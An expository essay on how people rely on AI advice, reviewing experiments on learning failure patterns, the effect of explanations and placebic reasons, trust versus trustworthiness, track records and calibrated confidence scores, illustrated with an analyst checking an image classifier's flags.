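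Users also have to decide what one failure implies about the next task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI to create diagrams, with error rates of 10, 30 or 50 per cent on easier or harder tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. They may have accepted that an AI can fail at something simple and still be useful elsewhere. The experiment didn't test whether they could predict where the AI would fail.

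### Rare, changed and unforeseen cases

Experiments usually include far more failures than users meet at work. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a third of the items came from groups on which the AI did badly, and the StarCraft agent failed in about a third of the waves. If one in 200 of the analyst's flags shows trucks parked together in fog, and the analyst reviews 50 flags a week, the analyst will see one about every four weeks, with a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in eight weeks. By then, the analyst may have forgotten the lesson, so refresher examples or an on-screen reminder could help more than a longer initial course.

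Lessons also go out of date. Many of the weaknesses that people could have learned about GPT-3.5's mathematics were not prominent in GPT-4o. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest rerunning the analysis and updating the descriptions whenever a model changes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also urges developers to tell users about changes so they can adjust their expectations. But a new description may not change an old habit. A user who has learned to double-check a model's algebra needs to hear that this is no longer necessary and what to check instead.

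Even up-to-date lessons will miss some failures because, as Stringham and colleagues point out, a search cannot find a pattern that is absent from the test data. Researchers discovered the Amidar agent's weakness only when they altered the game for another purpose. If the agency starts using a new type of camera, the analyst can't assume that the list of failures found with the old cameras is complete. Until someone has tested the classifier on the new images, the analyst should check a sample by eye, including some images the classifier didn't flag.

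## Do explanations lead people to rely on AI correctly?

When the analyst's agency starts using a new type of camera, nobody has yet listed the classifier's failures on the new images. An explanation with each flag might help by showing when a flag rests on a bad reason. But explanations might also make the analyst more willing to follow flags in general, including false ones. Researchers can distinguish these effects by recording what people do with right and wrong advice, but not by using a trust questionnaire.

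### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A simple method is to count how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this count includes cases in which the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. Their method has people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. It uses two measures, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer terms, these are a switching rate and a resistance rate:

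switching rate = times a user who was wrong switched to correct advice ÷ times a user who was wrong received correct advice

resistance rate = times a user who was right kept their answer despite wrong advice ÷ times a user who was right received wrong advice

A low switching rate indicates underreliance, and a low resistance rate indicates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to score 100 per cent on both, partly because some AI errors are random, so nobody can learn to spot them.

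Suppose the analyst and the classifier disagree about 60 images. The classifier is right about 40 of them and the analyst about the other 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the classifier's correct answer | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Kept their own correct answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Right in the end | 40 of 60 (67%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

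With explanations, the analyst follows the classifier 46 times instead of 36, and would probably report more trust in it. But the analyst gets only two more answers right, because the explanations prevent six mistakes and cause four new ones. If the classifier had been right about only 20 of the 60 images, and the analyst had followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, explanations would have reduced the number of right answers from 38 to 33. At these rates, explanations improve accuracy only if the classifier is right in more than 57 per cent of the disagreements. So a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the analyst has become better at telling good advice from bad.

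Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right about 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it judged half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced that answer, highlighted by LIME.

The highlights raised the switching rate from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. The resistance rate fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. Trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. So the explanations seem to have improved reliance without raising trust, the opposite of the risk in the invented example. The evidence is fairly weak, however. The rise in switching was only just statistically significant, and even with highlights people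 were right about only 56.3 per cent of the reviews, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### When persuasion looks like improvement

Before 2020, many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI 74.6 per cent, so people would have done better still by leaving the task to the AI. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

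The team therefore gave people an AI about as accurate as they were. They recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either for the AI's answer alone or for the two likeliest answers. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI because it was right only 84 per cent of the time.

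On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

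This flat average hid two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but more accurate on the book reviews. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to be more careful.

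The researchers also tried explaining both answers only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to a logic question still has to work out the right one.

The researchers probably made the explanations for the logic questions more misleading than necessary by writing a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong option, people read a competent argument for it that had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. These results therefore indicate how people respond to persuasive arguments, and faithful explanations might do less harm. But on the beer reviews, the harm came from highlights generated by LIME, which were not designed to persuade.

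### Making people think before they see the advice

People may also follow wrong advice because they never examine the explanation closely. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They tested three designs meant to interrupt this habit: people had to press a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first and then have the chance to change it, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

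The experiment had 199 participants. Each saw pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one.

| How often people chose the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Designs that prompt thought |
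|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs reduced agreement with it from 64 to 48 per cent. This is a large effect for a simple change, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from 72 to roughly 67 per cent. These designs are therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than missing a right one.

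The experiment doesn't show whether explanations help, because every version with an AI included them. It does give another reason to be cautious about trust ratings, since people who reported more trust in the AI agreed more with its wrong suggestions about the ingredient, but not significantly more with its right ones. The benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly on the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement.

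Schemmer and colleagues also ask people to answer before seeing the AI's answer when they measure reliance. If this step makes people think harder, the method may underestimate overreliance among users who see the AI's answer immediately, as most users do. The analyst, for example, normally sees an image only after the classifier has flagged it.

### The cost of checking

Ignoring an explanation can be a reasonable choice if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Overreliance changed when the researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations or the payment for a right answer. In the last study, they also measured how much different explanations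 were worth to people.

An earlier version of the work, *When Do XAI Methods Work* (2022), reports a study of 340 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on difficult mazes but not on easy ones. People can solve an easy maze almost as quickly as they can check the AI's answer. When the maze is difficult, following the path the AI has drawn is much less work than searching for one, and a wrong path must cross a wall somewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a right answer paid more.

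This may explain some of the disappointing results in other experiments. A few highlighted words aren't enough to show whether a beer review is positive, so a careful person still has to read the whole review. A heat map over two trucks also saves the analyst no work, because they must still look for signs of loading. Two frames taken ten minutes apart, with a crate circled in each, would let the analyst check the flag in seconds.

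Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations, because anyone can verify a path with certainty. A loan officer can't check in the same way whether an applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest only that the effort of checking accounts for part of some earlier null results.

Explanations could also save users effort by leaving out what they already know. Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), a research group at Northwestern University, adapted SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the input's features. The new version highlights information that complements what the person is already using. For the analyst, who always looks at the trucks, it might highlight the tracks on the ground.

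### What many studies show together

Later reviews support the doubts that Bansal and Buçinca's teams raised. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and to increase it when the people were better. Results were also worse for decisions than for creative tasks such as writing.

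Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the explanation, because the studies with explanations may also have used harder tasks or different participants, which could hide a benefit. But according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a separate meta-analysis similarly found that AI advice improved people's performance and that explaining the advice added nothing further.

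The evidence on trust is more positive. In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. But in Rong and colleagues' survey, only about half of the studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who already trust a system consider it easier to understand. The two sets of results are compatible, because explanations can raise trust without improving decisions.

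Explanations can affect reliance even when the average effect is zero. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of highlights and similar explanations of single decisions. Two found that the explanations improved reliance, two found that they harmed it, and one found no effect. The type of explanation matters too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples produced a higher switching rate than explanations based on features alone, but a lower resistance rate than no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent. This is a real case of the pattern in the analyst's 60 images, although the wide range leaves the size of the harm uncertain.

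### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words or simple lists. Language models instead explain their answers in fluent prose, which people may find more convincing. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study by asking people to read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and estimate how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

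The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal estimate of whether it was right. People's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the tone of the original explanations was part of what had misled people. The study measured people's confidence in an answer, and users with something at stake might act differently.

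In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can find a contradiction without knowing the subject, so software that pointed out contradictions might help them, but only with the wrong answers that contain them.

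*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they would rely more on an AI followed its advice more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. They also used its explanations slightly more often, but people who used the underlying evidence said they would rely on the AI less. Reading the evidence may have made them sceptical, or they may have read it because they were already sceptical.

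In one of the most careful recent tests, published in November 2026, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Everyone saw photographs of each car, its specifications and the model's overall verdict. Some also saw the model's verdicts based on only the photographs or only the specifications, and some saw written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

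| What people saw besides the overall verdict | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| An explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Overall accuracy rises down the table, and the pooled effect of explanations was statistically significant, though only just. But people also overrode wrong advice less often when they had more information. This drop was significant for separate verdicts but not for explanations. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people mostly agreed with the model more, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Since the model was usually right, this raised their accuracy. Even the best group would have done better by always following the model, which was right 75 per cent of the time.

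The separate verdicts changed what people did only when the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed. People then followed the advice more, as though agreement made it more likely to be right. In this experiment it didn't, because the researchers had selected cars so that the model was equally accurate whether its separate verdicts agreed or not. The participants' assumption was still reasonable, since agreement between two kinds of evidence is often a good sign in ordinary use. Disagreement might have been a useful warning outside the experiment, but it had no effect on their decisions.

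Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on reliance on generative AI and concluded that overreliance fell when explanations were designed to help people verify an answer. It also fell when the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person or criticised its own answer. This fits the finding that people rely less on wrong answers when they have sources. Sources let users check an answer, which a longer explanation may not do.

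### Explanations without content

An explanation can also satisfy people without telling them anything. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed this in 1978 by asking people in a queue for a photocopier to let someone go ahead. About 60 per cent agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. "Because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93 per cent, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. When the person wanted to make more copies, the empty reason no longer helped. People seem to pay more attention to reasons when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

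Researchers call explanations like this placebic, after the placebo pill. A placebic explanation for the analyst would be "The classifier flagged this image because it detected signs of loading." In a study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy food as much as real ones did. But people don't accept every empty explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a study in which placebic explanations raised trust when people believed they came from a human but not when they believed they came from a machine. In another study, people who saw meaningful heat maps differed in confidence from those who saw meaningless ones.

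Shymanski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 189 people who had to choose the best age to claim US retirement benefits. Everyone practised on ten cases and learned the right answers. A third also read useful explanations, a third read placebic ones and a third read none. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help, earning more money the closer they came to the best age.

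People who had read useful explanations earned significantly more than those who had read placebic explanations or none. Those who had read placebic explanations did no better than those who had read none. Yet the two groups that read explanations rated them as equally satisfying. This undermines satisfaction scales as a measure of an explanation's quality, because a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the useful explanations. The experiment was about learning a task, and it didn't test whether placebic explanations make people follow bad advice.

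### How seldom researchers test explanations with people

Most explanation methods have not been tested with people, even through a satisfaction survey. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the literature on explainable AI and found 18,254 papers. Only 126, or 0.7 per cent, included tests of their methods with people. Ashley Suh, one of the researchers, had expected 30 or 40 per cent. About half of the papers that claimed people could understand their methods included no test of that claim.

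The percentage is low partly because of how the team counted. Many of the 18,254 papers made no claim about users, and a keyword search can miss studies that describe their participants in unusual terms. Rong and colleagues cite a much higher figure, about 20 per cent, for the share of projects that involve people, but it covers only projects that evaluate explanations. By either count, most methods reach users without evidence that they help.

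There is also little agreement about what to test. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar in Germany where Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explanations across 160 publications. With so many to choose from, developers can easily find one on which their method does well.

### Trust or trustworthiness as the goal

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should use explanations to make systems trustworthy, rather than to increase trust. It gives three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust: the user may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the user may not understand it. When an explanation reveals a fault, lower trust is the right result, as it was with the wolf classifier.

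Their argument depends on an unusual definition. A system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if it meets two conditions:

- it works properly in that context;
- the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it.

The justification condition depends on the person as well as the system. On this definition, a new system for detecting cancer could be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. An explanation could give the oncologist good grounds for believing that the system works, without making it work any better.

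Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and long-term reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. Designers can control how well a system works and what evidence they supply with it, but trust also depends on advertising, other people's opinions and the user's past experience. An untrustworthy system that people trust can do great harm. Over time, users should come to trust a system more if it works well, but they will eventually be disappointed by one that only seems good.

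The experiments seem to weaken the practical reason for this argument, because they show that designers have some easy ways to raise trust. Longer answers made people more confident in language models, and in one study empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones. But these results strengthen the moral reason, because if a developer can raise trust without improving the system or telling users anything about it, then a rise in trust is a poor goal and a poor sign of success.

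The long-term reason is plausible but far from certain. Forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that users could abandon a trustworthy system after seeing it make a few mistakes, before it had time to earn their trust.

The claim that explanations help to justify a user's belief is the hardest to assess. Kästner and colleagues treat it as a claim about knowledge, which experiments on people's feelings can't settle. They also limit it to accurate explanations, and LIME's highlights or a model's stated reasons may not be accurate. The experiments are still relevant to which explanations could justify a belief. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, that an explanation should look worse when the system is wrong, applies here too. Empty explanations clearly fail this test, and so does length alone. A path drawn through a maze passes because a false path crosses a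 wall.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues, more radically, that qualified experts should test and certify a system's performance instead of trying to explain an opaque model to its users after the fact. In Kästner and colleagues' terms, a good certificate could justify the oncologist's belief without any explanation of how the system works.

But their definition concerns whether a system works properly in general, while most experiments on reliance test whether people can spot a particular wrong answer. The analyst might have excellent reasons to believe the classifier works well on the agency's images, yet be unable to tell which of tonight's flags are false. Explanations have been more helpful for judging systems in general. For example, they helped people choose the better of Ribeiro and colleagues' two newsgroup classifiers. An agency could therefore use explanations when deciding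 whether to adopt a classifier, and give the analyst evidence they can check quickly for each flag.

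## Reliability: track records, confidence and trust without explanation

If a classifier has been right often enough in tests, an agency could adopt it without being able to explain it. People already trust many things on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is certain why it works.

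### The case for a tested record

In medical ethics, such drugs have been used to question whether hospitals should insist on AI they can explain. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces on it. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, so their explanations are often less reliable than their trials. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning puts patients at risk for the sake of explanations that may be wrong. The proposed alternative is for regulators to approve each system for the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and to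 keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, make the same comparison with drug trials. They report that some of their consultancy's clients preferred a simplified explanation to the model itself, even though the explanation was much less accurate, because it was simple and tended to confirm what they already believed. These are anecdotes, but they describe a risk that a test record doesn't create.

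Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a philosophical defence of trusting computer simulations that nobody can check step by step. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. In the same way, researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that it is:

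- verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation, which checks that the results match the real world closely enough for the intended use;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models of the same thing agree;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source by itself.

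Only some of this carries over to the analyst's classifier. A programmer can verify the code of an epidemic simulation against the equations it implements, but there is no written definition of loading to verify the classifier against, so confidence in it has to come mostly from validation. Agreement between models is also less reassuring. Five classifiers that give the same answer provide little more evidence than one if developers trained them all on the same daytime pictures of ports.

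Durán and Formanek also require each source of evidence to be reliable, and admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. The agency has the same problem, because a test is no more reliable than the labels on its images, and someone has to vouch for the people who labelled them.

### What a record leaves out

A system's track record supports trust only in the kind of decision for which the system was tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, yet it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the same ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

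Supporters of tested records can correctly reply that nobody had validated the network for choosing treatment. But its accuracy on past patients did not reveal the problem. Someone had to notice how asthma affected its predictions and know enough medicine to see why this was misleading.

Later cases may also differ from those in the test, for example when the analyst's agency buys a new type of camera. Even when they don't, a high average can hide groups of cases that the classifier handles badly. If one image in 200 shows fog, a test of 1,000 images includes about five foggy ones. A classifier that fails on all five loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, and five images are too few to reveal a pattern. To find out how well it handles fog, testers would have to collect foggy images deliberately.

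Nor does even a good record tell the analyst which of tonight's flags are false.

Some ethicists argue that a medical system helps patients only if doctors interpret its output well and patients accept it, so a less accurate system that doctors understand could lead to better treatment. This is possible, but most experiments on reliance give little reason to expect it, since explanations seldom improved people's final decisions.

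### How people respond to accuracy figures

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how members of the public use the accuracy a developer states for a model and the accuracy they observe for themselves. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their partners again. For each of 40 dates, they read a profile, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

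The instructions either gave the model's accuracy in earlier tests as 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent or didn't mention it. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated figure differed. Halfway through, people learned how many of the first 20 dates they had predicted correctly and that the model had predicted 80 per cent of them correctly.

People switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90 or 95 per cent. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, and 1.4 per cent afterwards, which was still statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

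In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right about either 55 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates. After people had seen it do badly, the accuracy stated in the instructions (60 or 90 per cent) no longer made a significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's results on the first 20 dates but gave everyone identical predictions for the rest. People who had seen better results followed the model more, whatever its stated accuracy. A further analysis suggested that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

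Users are sensible to give experience more weight than a developer's claim, but 20 cases are not much experience. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. An analyst who judges a classifier by its first 20 flags could easily trust it far too much or too little.

Stated accuracy figures can also raise trust when they shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of detecting deception, people trusted a machine more when shown any accuracy figure for it, even 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Explaining the figure as a frequency, such as 5 right out of every 10, almost removed this effect.

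### Calibrated confidence

Many systems also give a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that a particular output is correct. Unlike the overall record, this score applies to the specific image the analyst is looking at. A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Lee and See use calibration in a different sense, which concerns a user's trust.

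The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − confidence in band|

Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 40 with 60 per cent confidence.

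| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, so confidence differs from accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. The system is overconfident in both bands, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

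A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. This system got 71 of its 100 answers right. If it had reported 71 per cent confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores wouldn't have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Users need confidence scores that vary between cases as well as being accurate on average.

Calibration, like overall accuracy, can hide poor performance on some groups of cases. Suppose the analyst's classifier gives each of 100 flags a confidence of 80 per cent, half of them by day and half at night, and is right about 48 of the daytime flags and 32 of the night-time ones. It appears perfectly calibrated because it is right about 80 of the 100, but its accuracy is 96 per cent by day and 64 per cent at night. An analyst who takes the score literally will therefore be too cautious by day and too trusting at night.

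### Do confidence scores improve decisions?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more, making a prediction before seeing any help from the AI. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated, in messages saying, for example, that it was "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people.

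With these messages, people switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, whereas without them people switched about equally often whatever its confidence. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case to the AI before seeing its answer. The scores therefore helped people adjust their trust from case to case, which is also the purpose of explanations.

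But the confidence scores did not make people's final predictions significantly more accurate. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the same cases were hard for both. When the AI's confidence was low, people were right to doubt it, but their own answers were no better. When its confidence was high, most people already agreed with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores might help more if people had information the AI lacked. They had tried to test this by withholding marital status from the AI in some groups, but doing so didn't significantly affect how much people trusted it.

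A second experiment replaced the confidence scores with bar charts showing how each attribute contributed to the prediction. The charts had no noticeable effect on when people followed the AI or on their accuracy. People arguing against explanation often cite this result, but it comes from only nine participants, compared with groups from the first experiment, so only a very large effect would have shown up. The evidence that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust is much stronger than the evidence that explanations didn't.

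Later studies support the finding about confidence only in part. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) again used a speed-dating prediction task, this time with 1,224 people. Some saw a model whose confidence was always between 50 and 80 per cent, and others saw one that was always above 80. In the groups where the model did badly on the first 20 dates, people with the more confident model rated its predictions as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right, but were not reliably more willing to follow them. The model's stated and observed accuracy had more influence on what people did.

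The two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang's participants saw the AI's confidence vary from case to case, so they could use it to distinguish between cases. Each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw a narrower range of scores, and confidence was only weakly related to accuracy for three of the four models in the study, so people who largely ignored it were not making much of a mistake.

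Two newer studies also differ. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low AI confidence significantly reduced people's trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that in a question-answering task, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. An analyst may therefore need some idea why the classifier is confident before acting on its confidence score.

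### When the confidence is wrong

The Zhang experiment used well-calibrated scores, but many systems don't provide them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 126 people an AI that helped them identify cities from photographs. Its accuracy was always 70 per cent, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent.

People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI. It rose by 7.2 points with the overconfident AI, because people followed more of its wrong advice, and by 6.5 points with the underconfident AI, because they rejected more of its correct advice. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. Their trust ratings were about the same as everyone else's.

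In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers explained whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on every practice answer. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly. They seem to have taken a warning about the confidence scores as a warning about the answers themselves. A more specific warning, such as "predictions given 80 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time", might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

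People can learn the correction from experience if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence to judge whether it was right. The AI was supposedly counting coloured dots, but there were equal numbers of each colour, so the dots gave no clue.

| The AI's confidence | Judged correctly, first 10 cases | Judged correctly, last 10 of 50 cases |
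|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the AI's confidence c into the user's estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each case, the user compares v with what happened and adjusts b and w. On average, people began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. Someone with those values would treat 60 per cent confidence from the AI as a 71 per cent chance of being right, so new users may trust an unsure AI too much.

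The experiment made learning easy because people found out after every case whether the AI was right, and the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge could have been correct 97 per cent of the time. Even so, 44 per cent of the people with reversed scores never learned to use them well. An analyst who seldom finds out what happened at a loading bay would probably learn more slowly.

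Designers could instead adjust the displayed score to allow for how people read probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) did this using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, and reports better decisions. It also describes an earlier study in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. In both cases, people may have improved only because they more often followed an AI that was more accurate than they were, as in some studies of explanations. An analyst who discovers that the displayed scores aren't real estimates may also stop believing them.

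### Why language models guess confidently

Li and Steyvers describe neural networks and language models as particularly prone to overconfidence, but the research they cite dates from 2017 to 2023. More recent evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, for example, reported overconfidence about coding tasks. These results don't give users a general correction to apply, because a model's calibration may differ between coding, medicine and law.

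Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that one reason models are overconfident is the way developers grade them. Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" earns.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on all 30, gets 6 right and scores 76. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 24 false answers and the first gave none. This scoring rewards guessing, as does training that rewards only correct final answers.

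Subtracting three points for each wrong answer would remove the incentive to guess, because answering would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75 per cent. The first model would still score 70, but the second would score 76 − 72 = 4. Users comparing models should therefore check the error rate and how often each model declines to answer, as well as accuracy.

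### When an update changes the record

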